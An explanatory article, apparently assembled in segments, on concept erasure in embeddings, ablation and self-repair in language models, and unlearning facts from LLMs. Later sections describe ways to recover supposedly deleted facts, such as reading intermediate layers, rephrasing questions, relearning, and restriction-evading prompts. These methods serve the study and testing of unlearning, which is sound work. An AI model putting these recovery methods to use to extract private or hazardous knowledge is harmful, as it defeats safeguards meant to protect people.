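Let β be the proportion of patients with a tube who have a pneumothorax, minus the proportion of patients without a tube who have one. The highest AUROC that imputation can achieve is

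AUROC = 1/2 + |β|/2

Suppose 80% of patients with a tube have a pneumothorax, and 20% of patients without a tube do. We pick one patient from each group and guess that the tube belongs to whoever has the pneumothorax. The guess is right if only the patient with the tube has a pneumothorax, which happens 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time. In another 32% of cases, both patients have the same diagnosis, so we guess at random and are right half the time. The total is 64% + 16% = 80%, so the ceiling is 0.8. The formula gives the same answer, since β is 0.6.

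An attack that exceeds the ceiling must be using conditional leakage, but a score below the ceiling does not rule it out, because erasure may have made the diagnosis harder to detect while leaving the tube detectable among patients who share a diagnosis. For this reason, He and colleagues also calculate a conditional AUROC, which compares only patients with the same diagnosis.

### Why the two kinds of guardedness conflict

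LEACE, the linear eraser described in the previous section, makes the average embedding the same for patients with and without tubes, a property that He and colleagues call global linear guardedness. Hiding the tube within each diagnosis instead requires the averages to match among patients with pneumothorax and, separately, among patients without it.

Suppose a linear score for detecting pneumothorax averages 10 for patients who have it and 0 for those who don't, whether or not they have a tube. This score has no conditional leakage. But with the proportions above, it averages 8 for patients with tubes and 2 for the others, which global guardedness forbids. One way to equalise the averages is to subtract 6 from every patient with a tube:

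| Patients | Average score before | Average score after |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax and tube | 10 | 4 |
| Pneumothorax, no tube | 10 | 10 |
| Tube, no pneumothorax | 0 | −6 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| **Everyone with a tube** | **8** | **2** |
| **Everyone without a tube** | **2** | **2** |

The overall averages now match, but among patients with the same diagnosis, those with tubes score 6 points lower. The score is also less useful, because the gap between patients with both conditions and patients with neither has shrunk from 10 points to 4.

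The proof generalises this example. If a linear score has no conditional leakage on average, its mean depends only on the diagnosis. Call the two means g₁ and g₀. The average score for patients with tubes differs from the average for those without by β(g₁ − g₀). Global guardedness requires this difference to be zero, so if β isn't zero, g₁ must equal g₀ and the score no longer separates the diagnoses on average. A release that keeps a linear signal for pneumothorax can therefore be guarded globally or within each diagnosis, but not both.

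A stronger eraser doesn't avoid the conflict. He et al. prove that if an embedding is completely independent of the tube but still contains information about a diagnosis associated with it, the embedding must have conditional leakage. Even when the tube and diagnosis aren't associated, global erasure can leave an xor pair, in which the embedding reveals nothing about the tube until the attacker learns the diagnosis.

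### The chest-tube experiment

He and colleagues tested this on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. About 88% of images with a tube showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without one, so β was 0.77 and the imputation ceiling was 0.886. They computed embeddings with RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays, and compared LEACE with their own method, TC-LEACE.

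TC-LEACE (task-conditional LEACE) deletes the directions, at most one per diagnosis, that separate patients with tubes from patients with the same diagnosis but no tubes. With two diagnoses, there are at most two such directions. The hospital needs tube and diagnosis labels to calculate the edit, but can then apply it to new embeddings without knowing the diagnosis.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
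|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the tube, diagnosis unknown | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Finding the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, with an AUROC of 0.771, yet the release would pass two common audits. A linear probe trained and tested on the data used to fit the eraser scored exactly 0.5, as LEACE guarantees, and the attack without the diagnosis scored 0.804, below the ceiling. The difference between TC-LEACE and LEACE in the first row comes from imputation that the hospital has already accepted, so an auditor who looked only at that row would wrongly conclude that TC-LEACE leaks more.

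TC-LEACE recovered 76% of the performance that the linear pneumothorax classifier had lost under LEACE. It gave almost no extra protection against the best attacker, usually a neural network, because both methods remove only linear information.

TC-LEACE's linear protection was also imperfect on new patients. Only 170 images showed a tube without a pneumothorax, and only about 100 of those could be used to estimate one of the directions in the 768-dimensional embeddings. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis did slightly better after TC-LEACE than after LEACE (0.624 against 0.606). Fitting TC-LEACE to the embeddings being released instead reduced linear attacks to about chance, but a neural network still reached 0.655.

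Orthogonalisation, an older privacy method, made the leak worse, raising a neural network's conditional AUROC from 0.877 to 0.944. The method subtracts the average difference between patients with and without tubes from the embeddings of those with tubes, much like subtracting 6 in the example. That difference is partly due to pneumothorax, so subtracting it marks the patients with tubes within each diagnosis.

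### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

To see how often this happens beyond one hospital and one attribute, He and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs with labels such as "smiling" and "high cheekbones". They chose 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the secret, and used embeddings from four general-purpose networks. The value of |β| ranged from 0 to 0.68, and most associations were weak.

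After LEACE, linear attacks on new people had an average AUROC of 0.54–0.55, but neural networks reached 0.86–0.90. Among people with the same task label, LEACE left 92–97% of the attackers' original advantage over chance. TC-LEACE reduced the conditional AUROC by less than an additional 0.01.

TC-LEACE's benefit for the task depended on the strength of the association. In the third of pairs with the strongest associations, it recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that LEACE had lost in comparisons between people with and without the secret attribute. In the weakest third, it did slightly worse than LEACE, probably because it can delete two directions instead of one. The planned test of this benefit across all 85 pairs was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

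A hospital can estimate in advance whether the change is worthwhile by using a formula from He and colleagues that predicts this part of LEACE's downside from the original embeddings. On the faces, the formula's average error was about 0.003. For hospitals worried about nonlinear attackers, they recommend either legal and technical limits on who can obtain the embeddings or a nonlinear eraser that works within each diagnosis, which they haven't built.

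## Switching off one component of a language model

Interpretability researchers study how trained models work internally. A standard method is ablation, which means switching off part of a model and running it again to see what changes. Here the content to be removed is an ability, such as working out who received a drink in a story. If an ablation changes nothing, the part may still have had a role in the ability, because other parts of the model could be producing the same output in its place.

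### Heads, layers and the residual stream

The language model GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each word of the text, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream. Every component takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, while MLPs process each word separately. After the last layer, the model rescales the stream (normalisation) and converts it into a score, or logit, for every possible next word. If one word's logit is 1 higher than another's, the model gives it about 2.7 times the probability.

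Researchers usually ablate a component in one of three ways. Zero ablation replaces its output with zeros, mean ablation uses its average output over many texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text. Suppose one number in a head's output is 7 for the current text, averages 5 over many texts, and is 4 for another text chosen at random. The three methods would set it to 0, 5 and 4, respectively.

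Later components may rely on this number being around 5, so setting it to zero can disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the sentence. Mean ablation removes only what varies between texts. Resampling uses a value the model produces on another text, but the result depends on the text chosen, so researchers average the results over several texts.

### Backup heads

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They subtracted the other name's logit from the correct name's. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the other.

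Three heads, called "name movers", find "Mary" in the sentence and copy it to the output. The researchers ablated all three by replacing their outputs with averages from sentences with the same structure but unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. The eight most influential of these are called backup name movers. Before the ablation, four of them behaved much like the name movers, two copied both names equally and two favoured "John".

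The 5% result shows that the name movers aren't necessary as long as the rest of the model is intact. It doesn't show that they are unused, since in the intact model they contribute more to the correct answer than any other heads. Wang and colleagues give the example of two identical circuits joined by an OR, so the model succeeds if either works. Ablating one changes nothing, even though both were running, but ablating both destroys the ability, just as information held in two identical fields of a dataset is lost only when both are removed.

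Testing every combination of heads is rarely practical. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 487,344 sets of three. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, instead start with a known set, the name movers. They ablate these heads, then ablate each of the other 141 in turn and measure how much more it matters than it did in the intact model. Ranking heads by this increase separated the eight known backups from the rest with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that examined only the intact model.

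On the sentences tested, ablating the name movers reduced the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects, so adding up separate ablations would have missed nearly half of it.

### Direct effects and self-repair

Redundancy in a model can take several forms. Two components may already do the same job, as in the OR example. A later component may change its output because an earlier one is missing, within the same forward pass (one run of the model). Researchers call this self-repair. Further training, which changes the model's weights, may also rebuild an ability in different neurons.

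Researchers measure self-repair by comparing a component's direct effect, which is what the component itself adds to a word's logit, with the total change in the logit when it is ablated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is the difference, −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The table shows how this could happen. Its figures are invented, except those for the head and the total change.

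| Contribution to the correct word's logit | Normal run | Head ablated |
|---|---|---|
| The head | 0.5 | 0 |
| A later backup head | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| A later neuron that lowers the logit | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| All other components | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| Effect of the change in normalisation | – | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **9.8** |

The backup head supplies 0.1 of the repair. The neuron supplies another 0.1 because it normally cancels part of what the removed head writes, and now it has less to cancel. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. Normalisation supplies the last 0.1. It divides the stream by its size, and removing the head makes the stream about 1% smaller, so every remaining contribution grows by about 1%. This part of the repair would occur even if no other component responded.

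Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated single heads in several families of models on ordinary text. The models compensated to some degree for the loss of many heads in later layers, but this self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

Rushing and Nanda attribute around 30% to normalisation, but they describe this figure as a share of the head's direct effect in one place and as a share of the repair in another. The two shares can differ a lot. In the table, normalisation makes up for 20% of the direct effect and accounts for 33% of the repair. They advise treating the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

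Newer experiments attributed a smaller share of the repair to normalisation. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, removed ten heads that copy the correct name in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model. Of the 0.97 logits of repair, 0.51 came from backup components and 0.32 from heads that normally suppress the answer, leaving 0.14, about 14%, for normalisation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put normalisation's share at no more than 4.5% in four other models. The experiments used different tasks and ablations, so the share probably isn't a fixed property of language models.

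Much of the remaining repair can come from a few neurons. In the final layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, Rushing and Nanda found that a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of a head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But which neurons do this depends on the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of words.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla as it completed factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. After an ablation, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, and MLPs that normally lowered the answer's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the answer's logit.

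The paper also reports that at layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the response from prompt to prompt. The response there was very predictable but still incomplete, and the 92% is not the share of the effect it restored.

Wang and colleagues guessed that backups develop because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and so favor robustness, but they haven't tested this.

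### Whether larger models compensate as well

Gupta and colleagues repeated the name task on six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. In each model they ablated enough name-copying heads to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the ablation while holding selected backup heads and the suppression heads at their normal outputs, so that those heads couldn't respond.

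| Parameters | Direct contribution removed | Logit difference lost | Lost when other heads can't respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 (a gain) | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 (a gain) | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 (a gain) | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smaller models compensated fully, but the largest compensated for only about a third of what the researchers had removed. One reason is that suppression heads normally subtract about 1.1 logits from the answer in the smallest model, compared with 0.2 in the largest. When the signal these heads respond to weakens, they subtract less, so the smallest model can recover more.

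The largest model still has working backup heads. Holding only those heads at their normal outputs raised its loss from 0.58 to 0.88. Gupta and colleagues suggest that opposing changes in other heads may hide part of the backups' contribution, but they leave this to future work.

Ahmad and colleagues question whether backups switch on at all. They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the correct answer. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons, λ, from 1 (normal) through 0 (no information about truth) to −1 (the signal for the opposite answer). They then measured how much other components supported the correct answer, and found that the effect of most components followed a straight line:

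E(λ) = a + γλ

Suppose a is 1 and γ is −3. The component's effect is −2 in a normal run, 1 when the signal is absent and 4 when it is reversed. An ordinary ablation would show only the change from −2 to 1, where the component switches from opposing the answer to supporting it, as if the damage had activated a backup. All three effects lie on one line, which shows that the component responds to the signal in the same way throughout.

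Of 81 components that the main neurons could influence, 68 followed such a line, and 52 of those had a negative slope. The researchers had selected components that promote or suppress words about truth, so these numbers don't show how common such opposition is in the whole model. But the idea fits the backup heads, because Gong and colleagues found that the heads' response grew step by step as more name movers were removed.

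Published repair figures are also harder to compare because zero, mean and resample ablation each set λ to a different value, and λ also changes from sentence to sentence. Two studies may therefore report different amounts of self-repair partly because they disturbed the signal by different amounts.

GPT-2 may be an unusual model to generalise from. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, each layer in much of the network partly reverses what the previous layer added. They found this in ordinary runs, without ablation, but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi. Where it occurs, ablating a layer also weakens the next layer's correction, so the output changes by less than the ablated layer's contribution.

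The older finding that models compensate for ablations has held up in larger models, but the amount of compensation varies too much between models for a measurement in one to apply to another. Evidence for identifiable backup heads is weaker outside GPT-2. Gong and colleagues used their method to look for heads that continue repeated sequences in eight other models. The selected heads filled the gaps in the known circuits better than random heads in all eight models, but better than the next strongest heads of the same type in only five.

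### Retraining after a removal

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, tested whether a deleted concept returns after more training. They trained small language models to label names of people, places and organisations, and ranked the neurons by how differently each responded to place names. They then set the weights of the top half to zero and retrained the models on the same task.

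In DistilBERT, a small version of BERT, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After retraining for two passes through the training data, it was back to 0.915. Place names had been most strongly associated with neurons in the last layer, but afterwards with neurons two layers earlier. The neurons that took over had often already responded to related words. One that had responded to "Egyptian" also came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian".

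The model regained the ability when it was retrained after the neurons were deleted, but this is weak evidence that its knowledge of place names survived the deletion. The retraining data contained the answers, and the original model had needed only three passes to learn the task, so the model may have simply learned it again. The experiment needed a control model that had never learned the concept.

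The ranking may also have missed the most important neurons. In another model, DistilGPT2, deleting the supposed place-name neurons lowered the F1 score by only 0.05, while deleting the same number of random neurons lowered it by 0.22.

Retraining can also test whether a deletion removed information from the input. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used this test on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, after replacing a random 90% of each picture's pixels with the average colour. The accuracy of a network trained on normal pictures fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on the damaged pictures reached 63.5%, so most of the drop came from showing the first network unfamiliar pictures. An ablation that ruins performance can therefore also mislead, because the information may remain in a form that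 the existing network can't use.

The researchers then removed the pixels that various methods rated most important to the network's decision. With three widely used methods, the retrained networks performed better than after random deletion. Two methods that combine many noisy estimates reduced performance much more than random deletion did. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) reports a similar result on smaller pictures, where three methods could remove up to 70% of the pixels before the retrained networks became less accurate.

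Hooker and colleagues write that if accuracy doesn't fall when pixels are deleted, either those pixels were uninformative or other pixels held the same information. To distinguish the two, they recommend deleting progressively more of the picture and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy, which would suggest that the last copy of the information was deleted.

Even then, the test depends on the pattern of the deleted pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the test has a persistent bias related to how blurry a method's importance map is. Redundancy between neighbouring pixels is a likely cause, because a network can often fill in scattered missing pixels from those around them but has much less information for filling in a solid patch of the same total size.

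## Deleting facts from a trained language model

A developer may need to remove a fact from a language model after training, perhaps because someone has asked for their personal data to be deleted or the fact could help somebody build a weapon. Training a new model without the relevant documents (exact unlearning) is slow and expensive, so most methods change the existing model's weights instead. Others leave the weights alone and alter the model's inputs, internal activity or outputs while it runs. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that compares thirteen unlearning methods, warns that these runtime methods may suppress the answer without changing the representation behind it.

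Changing a language model's weights to delete a fact can also fail if the same fact is encoded elsewhere in the weights. This failure is hard to detect in a large model because nobody can read most of the facts in its weights.

### A network small enough to read

Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, avoided this problem by using two-layer networks trained on logical formulas. A typical example has 16 inputs, each on or off, and four clauses, each containing four inputs. The network should output "yes" if all the inputs in at least one clause are on. After training, certain neurons have large positive weights from the inputs of a particular clause, so a researcher can find the clause by looking at the weights.

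The researchers then compared three methods of erasing one clause, using settings chosen to stop the network from recognising that clause while preserving the others. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, changing the weights to increase the error on examples of the target clause. The task-vector method trains a copy of the network further on the target clause, then subtracts the resulting weight changes from the original weights. Distillation trains a new network, called the student, to imitate the original's outputs on examples of the other clauses only.

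Finally, they trained each erased network for up to 60 more epochs (passes through the training data) and recorded when it again recognised 80% of the target clause's examples.

| Erasure method | Training on the erased clause | Training on the other clauses only | Training on all clauses | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 epochs | Returned in 46% of runs, after 37 epochs | 9 epochs | 0.000–0.002 |
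| Task vector | 10 epochs | Returned in 83% of runs, after 14 epochs | 10 epochs | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 epochs | Never returned | Never returned | 0.99–1.01 |

The epochs are medians. The last column gives the cosine distance between the clause's weights before and after erasure, which is 0 if the two sets of weights point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles.

The distance can be 0 even when the network no longer recognises the clause. Suppose a neuron gives a weight of 1 to each of its clause's four inputs and responds when their total exceeds 3.5. Cutting each weight to 0.85 lowers the highest possible total to 3.4, so the neuron never responds. But the four weights are still equal, so their direction hasn't changed and the distance is still 0. Raising each weight by 0.03 is enough to make the neuron respond to the clause again.

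Training on other clauses can supply this small push. Kodama and colleagues tested whether it did so by chance by comparing the direction in which retraining moved the weights with the direction in which erasure had moved them. After task-vector erasure, more than 90% of the movement, on average, lay along the same line. Random movement would give about 30–40% for clauses of four to eight inputs. The set-up may explain some of the agreement, because the inputs in a clause play identical roles and their weights tend to rise and fall together. The match was less consistent after gradient ascent, with averages as low as 71%.

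The student started from random weights, so its distance of about 1 from the original is what two unrelated sets of weights would have on average. This distance doesn't prove that the clause is absent, because a new network trained on the same clause could store it in different neurons and be just as far from the original. When no two clauses shared an input, training the student on other clauses never restored the missing one, which is stronger evidence that it was absent. When some clauses did share an input, 6% of students regained the clause from training on the others, compared with 83% of the networks erased by gradient ascent.

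### Concept vectors that barely move

In *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) looked for single neurons that promote words about one concept. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by how strongly the neuron responds. Comparing that vector with the model's vocabulary shows which words it makes more likely. A vector for Harry Potter, for example, makes "Harry", "Hog", "Herm" and "wand" more likely. The researchers found 285 such concept vectors in two models with 7 billion parameters, and checked that damaging each one affected answers about its concept much more than answers about other concepts.

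They then tried to make the models unlearn these concepts. One method, gradient difference, combines gradient ascent on text about the target with ordinary training on other text. In Llama 2, it lowered the overlap between the model's new and original answers about the target to 0.13, on a scale where 1 means identical. Overlap for unrelated concepts also fell, to 0.24. Yet the cosine distance between the old and new concept vectors was only about 0.001.

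Destroying the concept vector directly was much more precise. Overlap fell to 0.53 for the target and only to 0.95 for unrelated concepts. But a score of 0.53 means that much of the knowledge was still available elsewhere, which is unsurprising given that the edit changed only one of more than 350,000 vectors.

The surviving vectors can also become active again. Gradient difference lowered their average activation on ordinary questions about the concept from 2.50 to 2.14, but five of six kinds of prompt designed to get around a model's restrictions raised it to between 2.54 and 3.51. Hong and colleagues chose concepts with clear, influential vectors, so other facts may be spread more widely and harder to find.

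### Answers in the intermediate layers

A fact can also be readable inside the model while it processes a question, even if the final answer doesn't contain it. Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, tested this with model editing, which changes selected weights to replace the answer to one question. They edited GPT-J, an open model from 2021, with ROME, which changes the MLP in one layer, and MEMIT, which changes the MLPs in several layers.

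Researchers can convert the residual stream into word probabilities at any layer, not only the last. A deleted answer often became likely in the middle layers and then disappeared before the last one. Patil and colleagues counted a recovery as successful if the answer was among 20 candidates. They argue this standard is fair because an attacker might be able to check several guesses, and nobody would consider a phone number private if it were on a list of 20.

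"Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?" (Patil et al., 2023) tested 587 facts that GPT-J knew, deleting one at a time. It tried to recover each deleted fact by reading the model's intermediate layers and by rephrasing the question. It also introduced a stronger deletion method that makes the word probabilities at intermediate layers as uniform as possible.

| Deletion method | Recovered from intermediate layers | Recovered by rephrasing |
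|---|---|---|
| ROME, standard | 38% | 29% |
| ROME, with intermediate layers erased | 2.4% | 28% |
| MEMIT, standard | 73% | 49% |
| MEMIT, with intermediate layers erased | 39% | 51% |

On a second set of facts, recovery after standard MEMIT reached 89%. MEMIT's edits also did less damage to neighbouring facts, so weaker edits may explain part of the difference.

Erasing the fact from the intermediate layers worked well with the ROME editing method but gave almost no protection against rephrased questions. Including paraphrases of the question in the deletion helped only if the attacker used exactly those paraphrases. With more aggressive edits, attackers recovered the fact less often, but accuracy on neighbouring facts fell by 28 percentage points.

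Some of these successes may be lucky guesses. If the answer is a country, a list of 20 plausible countries could include it even if the model never stored the fact. Luck can't explain all the successes, because a single guess from the intermediate layers was right 18% of the time after standard ROME.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Even a perfectly deleted fact is recoverable if the model retains other facts that imply it. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Wu, Yadav and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a fictitious woman, Camila Flores, whose child is Wyatt Ross. A model may no longer output this fact but still output that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Under the rules in the paper's test, those two facts imply the deleted one.

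They define deep unlearning as removing enough facts that the target can't be deduced from the rest. In this example, it is enough to delete the target and either of the other two facts. A set of deletions is minimal if restoring any one of them would make the target deducible again. There are often several such sets, so the researchers use the one that the method came closest to deleting completely:

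recall = facts deleted from the minimal set / all facts in the minimal set

accuracy = facts retained outside the minimal set / all facts outside it

A method that deletes only the fact about Camila's child has a recall of 1/2, while one that deletes everything has a recall of 1 but an accuracy of 0.

To test this, Wu and colleagues invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts, such as birthplaces and jobs, and wrote 48 rules connecting the relationships. They fine-tuned four language models on the facts, then used four unlearning methods to remove each of 55 target facts separately. When only the target had to be removed, gradient ascent could do so with little effect on other facts. Deep unlearning was much harder, because it sometimes required deleting more than ten facts.

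No combination of model and method averaged at least 0.8 on both recall and accuracy. The best average recall was 0.75 when accuracy had to be at least 0.8, and the best average accuracy was 0.77 when recall had to be at least 0.8. At that accuracy, removing one fact meant losing almost a quarter of the others. The losses were concentrated among facts closely related to the target. On the larger models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80% of the biographical facts but only about 60% of the family relationships.

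Even scores of 0.8 on both measures would not have protected the target, because a minimal set is defined so that leaving any one of its facts in the model makes the target deducible. Any recall below 1 therefore means that the target can still be deduced, although the reported values may be slightly too low because the researchers could search only some of the possible sets.

No complete list exists of the rules that connect real-world facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) therefore queries the model for facts related to the target, then uses a strong language model to judge whether someone could still infer the target from them. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) works backwards from the target to choose which supporting facts to remove. Both approaches can miss connections that nobody thought to look for.

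### Other languages and token embeddings

Models trained on several languages may store a separate copy of a fact for each one. Hong and colleagues found some evidence of this in an unaltered model. When they asked it about concepts in a language with little training data, the concept vectors' average activation fell from 2.50 to 1.51. The vectors that carry a concept in English therefore seem to overlap only partly with those used in other languages, so deleting the English ones might leave the others intact. But the test measured only activations, so it doesn't show how often a deleted answer would come back.

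Token embeddings are a better-established carrier of information about a concept. A token is a word or part of a word, and its embedding is the vector that represents it when it enters the model. The embeddings of "Hogwarts" and "wand" already have something in common before the first layer processes them. Methods for erasing a concept have mainly targeted the MLPs, but *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) adds a step, EMBER, that edits the embeddings as well.

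EMBER uses 300 sentences about the concept and 300 about other things. It breaks down the embeddings of the words in these sentences into shared directions, each used by only a few tokens. It then selects the directions that belong mainly to words about the concept and subtracts them from those words' embeddings. This affects at most 174 tokens, or 0.14% of the vocabulary.

Suslik and colleagues tried to remove 18 concepts, including Harry Potter, World War II and cannabis, from two models. They first used an existing unlearning method, such as RMU or CRISP, either alone or with EMBER. RMU trains a model so that text about the concept pushes its internal vectors in a random direction. CRISP trains it to suppress internal features that respond mainly to the concept. The researchers then briefly trained the models on paragraphs about the concept and asked them four-option multiple-choice questions,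 where guessing scores 25%.

| Accuracy after relearning | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 56% |
| RMU with EMBER | 47% | 47% |
| CRISP | 76% | 55% |
| CRISP with EMBER | 52% | 42% |

Before any erasure, Llama's accuracy was 84% and Gemma's was 73%. Combining EMBER with a similar edit to the MLPs lowered Llama's accuracy the most, to 35%. EMBER alone lowered it to 46%, while equally large random changes to the same embeddings lowered it only to 77%, so the direction of the edit matters as well as its size.

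EMBER clearly makes relearning less effective, but the table doesn't show how much knowledge survived, because the experiment had no control model that had never encountered the concept.

The edits also have side effects. Gemma could still describe Prince Harry after Harry Potter was erased, but when Valentine's Day was erased from Llama, a request for a romantic film ended in a repetitive loop. EMBER edits only English words, so tokens from other languages remain unchanged. It also doesn't edit the table of vectors the model uses to choose output words, because even small changes there badly damaged its writing. Gemma normally uses the same table for input and output, so editing only the input leaves an exact copy of the original embeddings in the model.

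### Separating hidden facts from removed ones

In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) designed a relearning test that can distinguish recovered facts from newly learned ones, because the retraining material doesn't contain the answers.

They begin with a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949, the original model's weights would have been slightly different. If unlearning has truly removed the date, the final weights should contain no trace of which year was correct. With Y as the correct answer, θ as the original weights and U(θ) as the weights after unlearning, this means

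I(U(θ); Y) = 0

Nobody can directly calculate how much of a deleted fact remains in a large model's weights, so researchers estimate it using independent facts. Suppose a model has unlearned the randomly chosen birth years of a thousand invented people. The tester retrains it on 800 of them and asks for the other 200. One person's birth year gives no clue to another's, so the retraining can't teach the model the remaining answers. But unlearning may have trained the model not to answer this kind of question correctly, and retraining on some of the facts can reverse that for all of them. If the model then gives the other 200 birth years correctly, they must still have been in its weights.

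Deeb and Roger used 785 facts in each test, retraining on four-fifths and testing on the rest. They checked the method with a model that had never seen the invented birth years. After retraining, its best score was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

They then tested RMU, gradient difference and training on wrong answers, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The target facts, which the model had learned in its original training, came from question sets on the dates of historical events, general academic subjects and hazardous knowledge. For every method, the unlearned model's accuracy after retraining was at least 88% of the original model's accuracy after the same retraining.

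This figure slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because a model can also get answers right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, for example, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%. That is 81% of the way from chance to the original score, so most of the information would have survived.

On the historical dates, retraining recovered much of the deleted knowledge even after the researchers increased RMU's strength until the model's accuracy on the material it was supposed to retain fell to 25%. They also tested RepNoise, a method designed to resist further training. After a wider search of training settings, retraining raised the RepNoise model's accuracy to that of the original model given the same training.

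The results were different for the invented birth years, which the model had learned by fine-tuning shortly before the researchers tried to remove them. RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. A model that had never seen the birth years would have a rate of around 31% if the original scored close to 100%, so those two methods may have removed nearly everything. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Unlearning tests that use newly taught facts, including those on Camila Flores's family, may therefore make removal look easier than it is for facts from a model's original training.

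A low recovery rate doesn't prove that the facts were removed. If a method suppressed each fact in a separate part of the model, retraining on some might not bring back the others. As a partial check, Deeb and Roger built a model that hid certain birth years but still gave others. Accuracy on the hidden ones was 35%, and retraining raised it to 83%. The test also needs facts that can't be inferred from each other, so it can't be used for abilities such as programming.

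### How the training text affects removal

How easily a fact can be removed also depends on how the training text presented it. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) fine-tuned models on 862 facts about 100 invented people, varying only the wording and arrangement of the text. They then tried to remove 100 of the facts.

They gradually increased the strength of the unlearning and compared how quickly the models lost the target facts and the others. A score of 0.5 means that they lost both at the same rate, and higher scores mean that they lost the targets faster. These are some of the scores for gradient ascent:

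| Training text | Llama 2 7B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence for each fact | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Three versions of each target fact, one of the others | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| One version of each target fact, three of the others | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Three versions of every fact | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Paragraphs about a person, with facts mixed together | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Paragraphs about a person, with one sentence for each fact | 0.61 | 0.57 |

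Paraphrasing only the target facts made them harder to remove, which may be because each version strengthened the model's memory of the fact. Paraphrasing everything made removal easier on Gemma but hardly changed it on Llama. The researchers suggest that varied wording leads a model to store facts in a more organised way, making them easier to separate from one another.

The arrangement of the text mattered more. When a paragraph combined several facts about the same person, gradient ascent was no better at removing the targets than at removing everything else. Giving each fact its own sentence within the same paragraph largely solved this. Keeping the mixed paragraphs but removing every fact about the chosen people also improved the scores, to 0.56 on Llama and 0.55 on Gemma.

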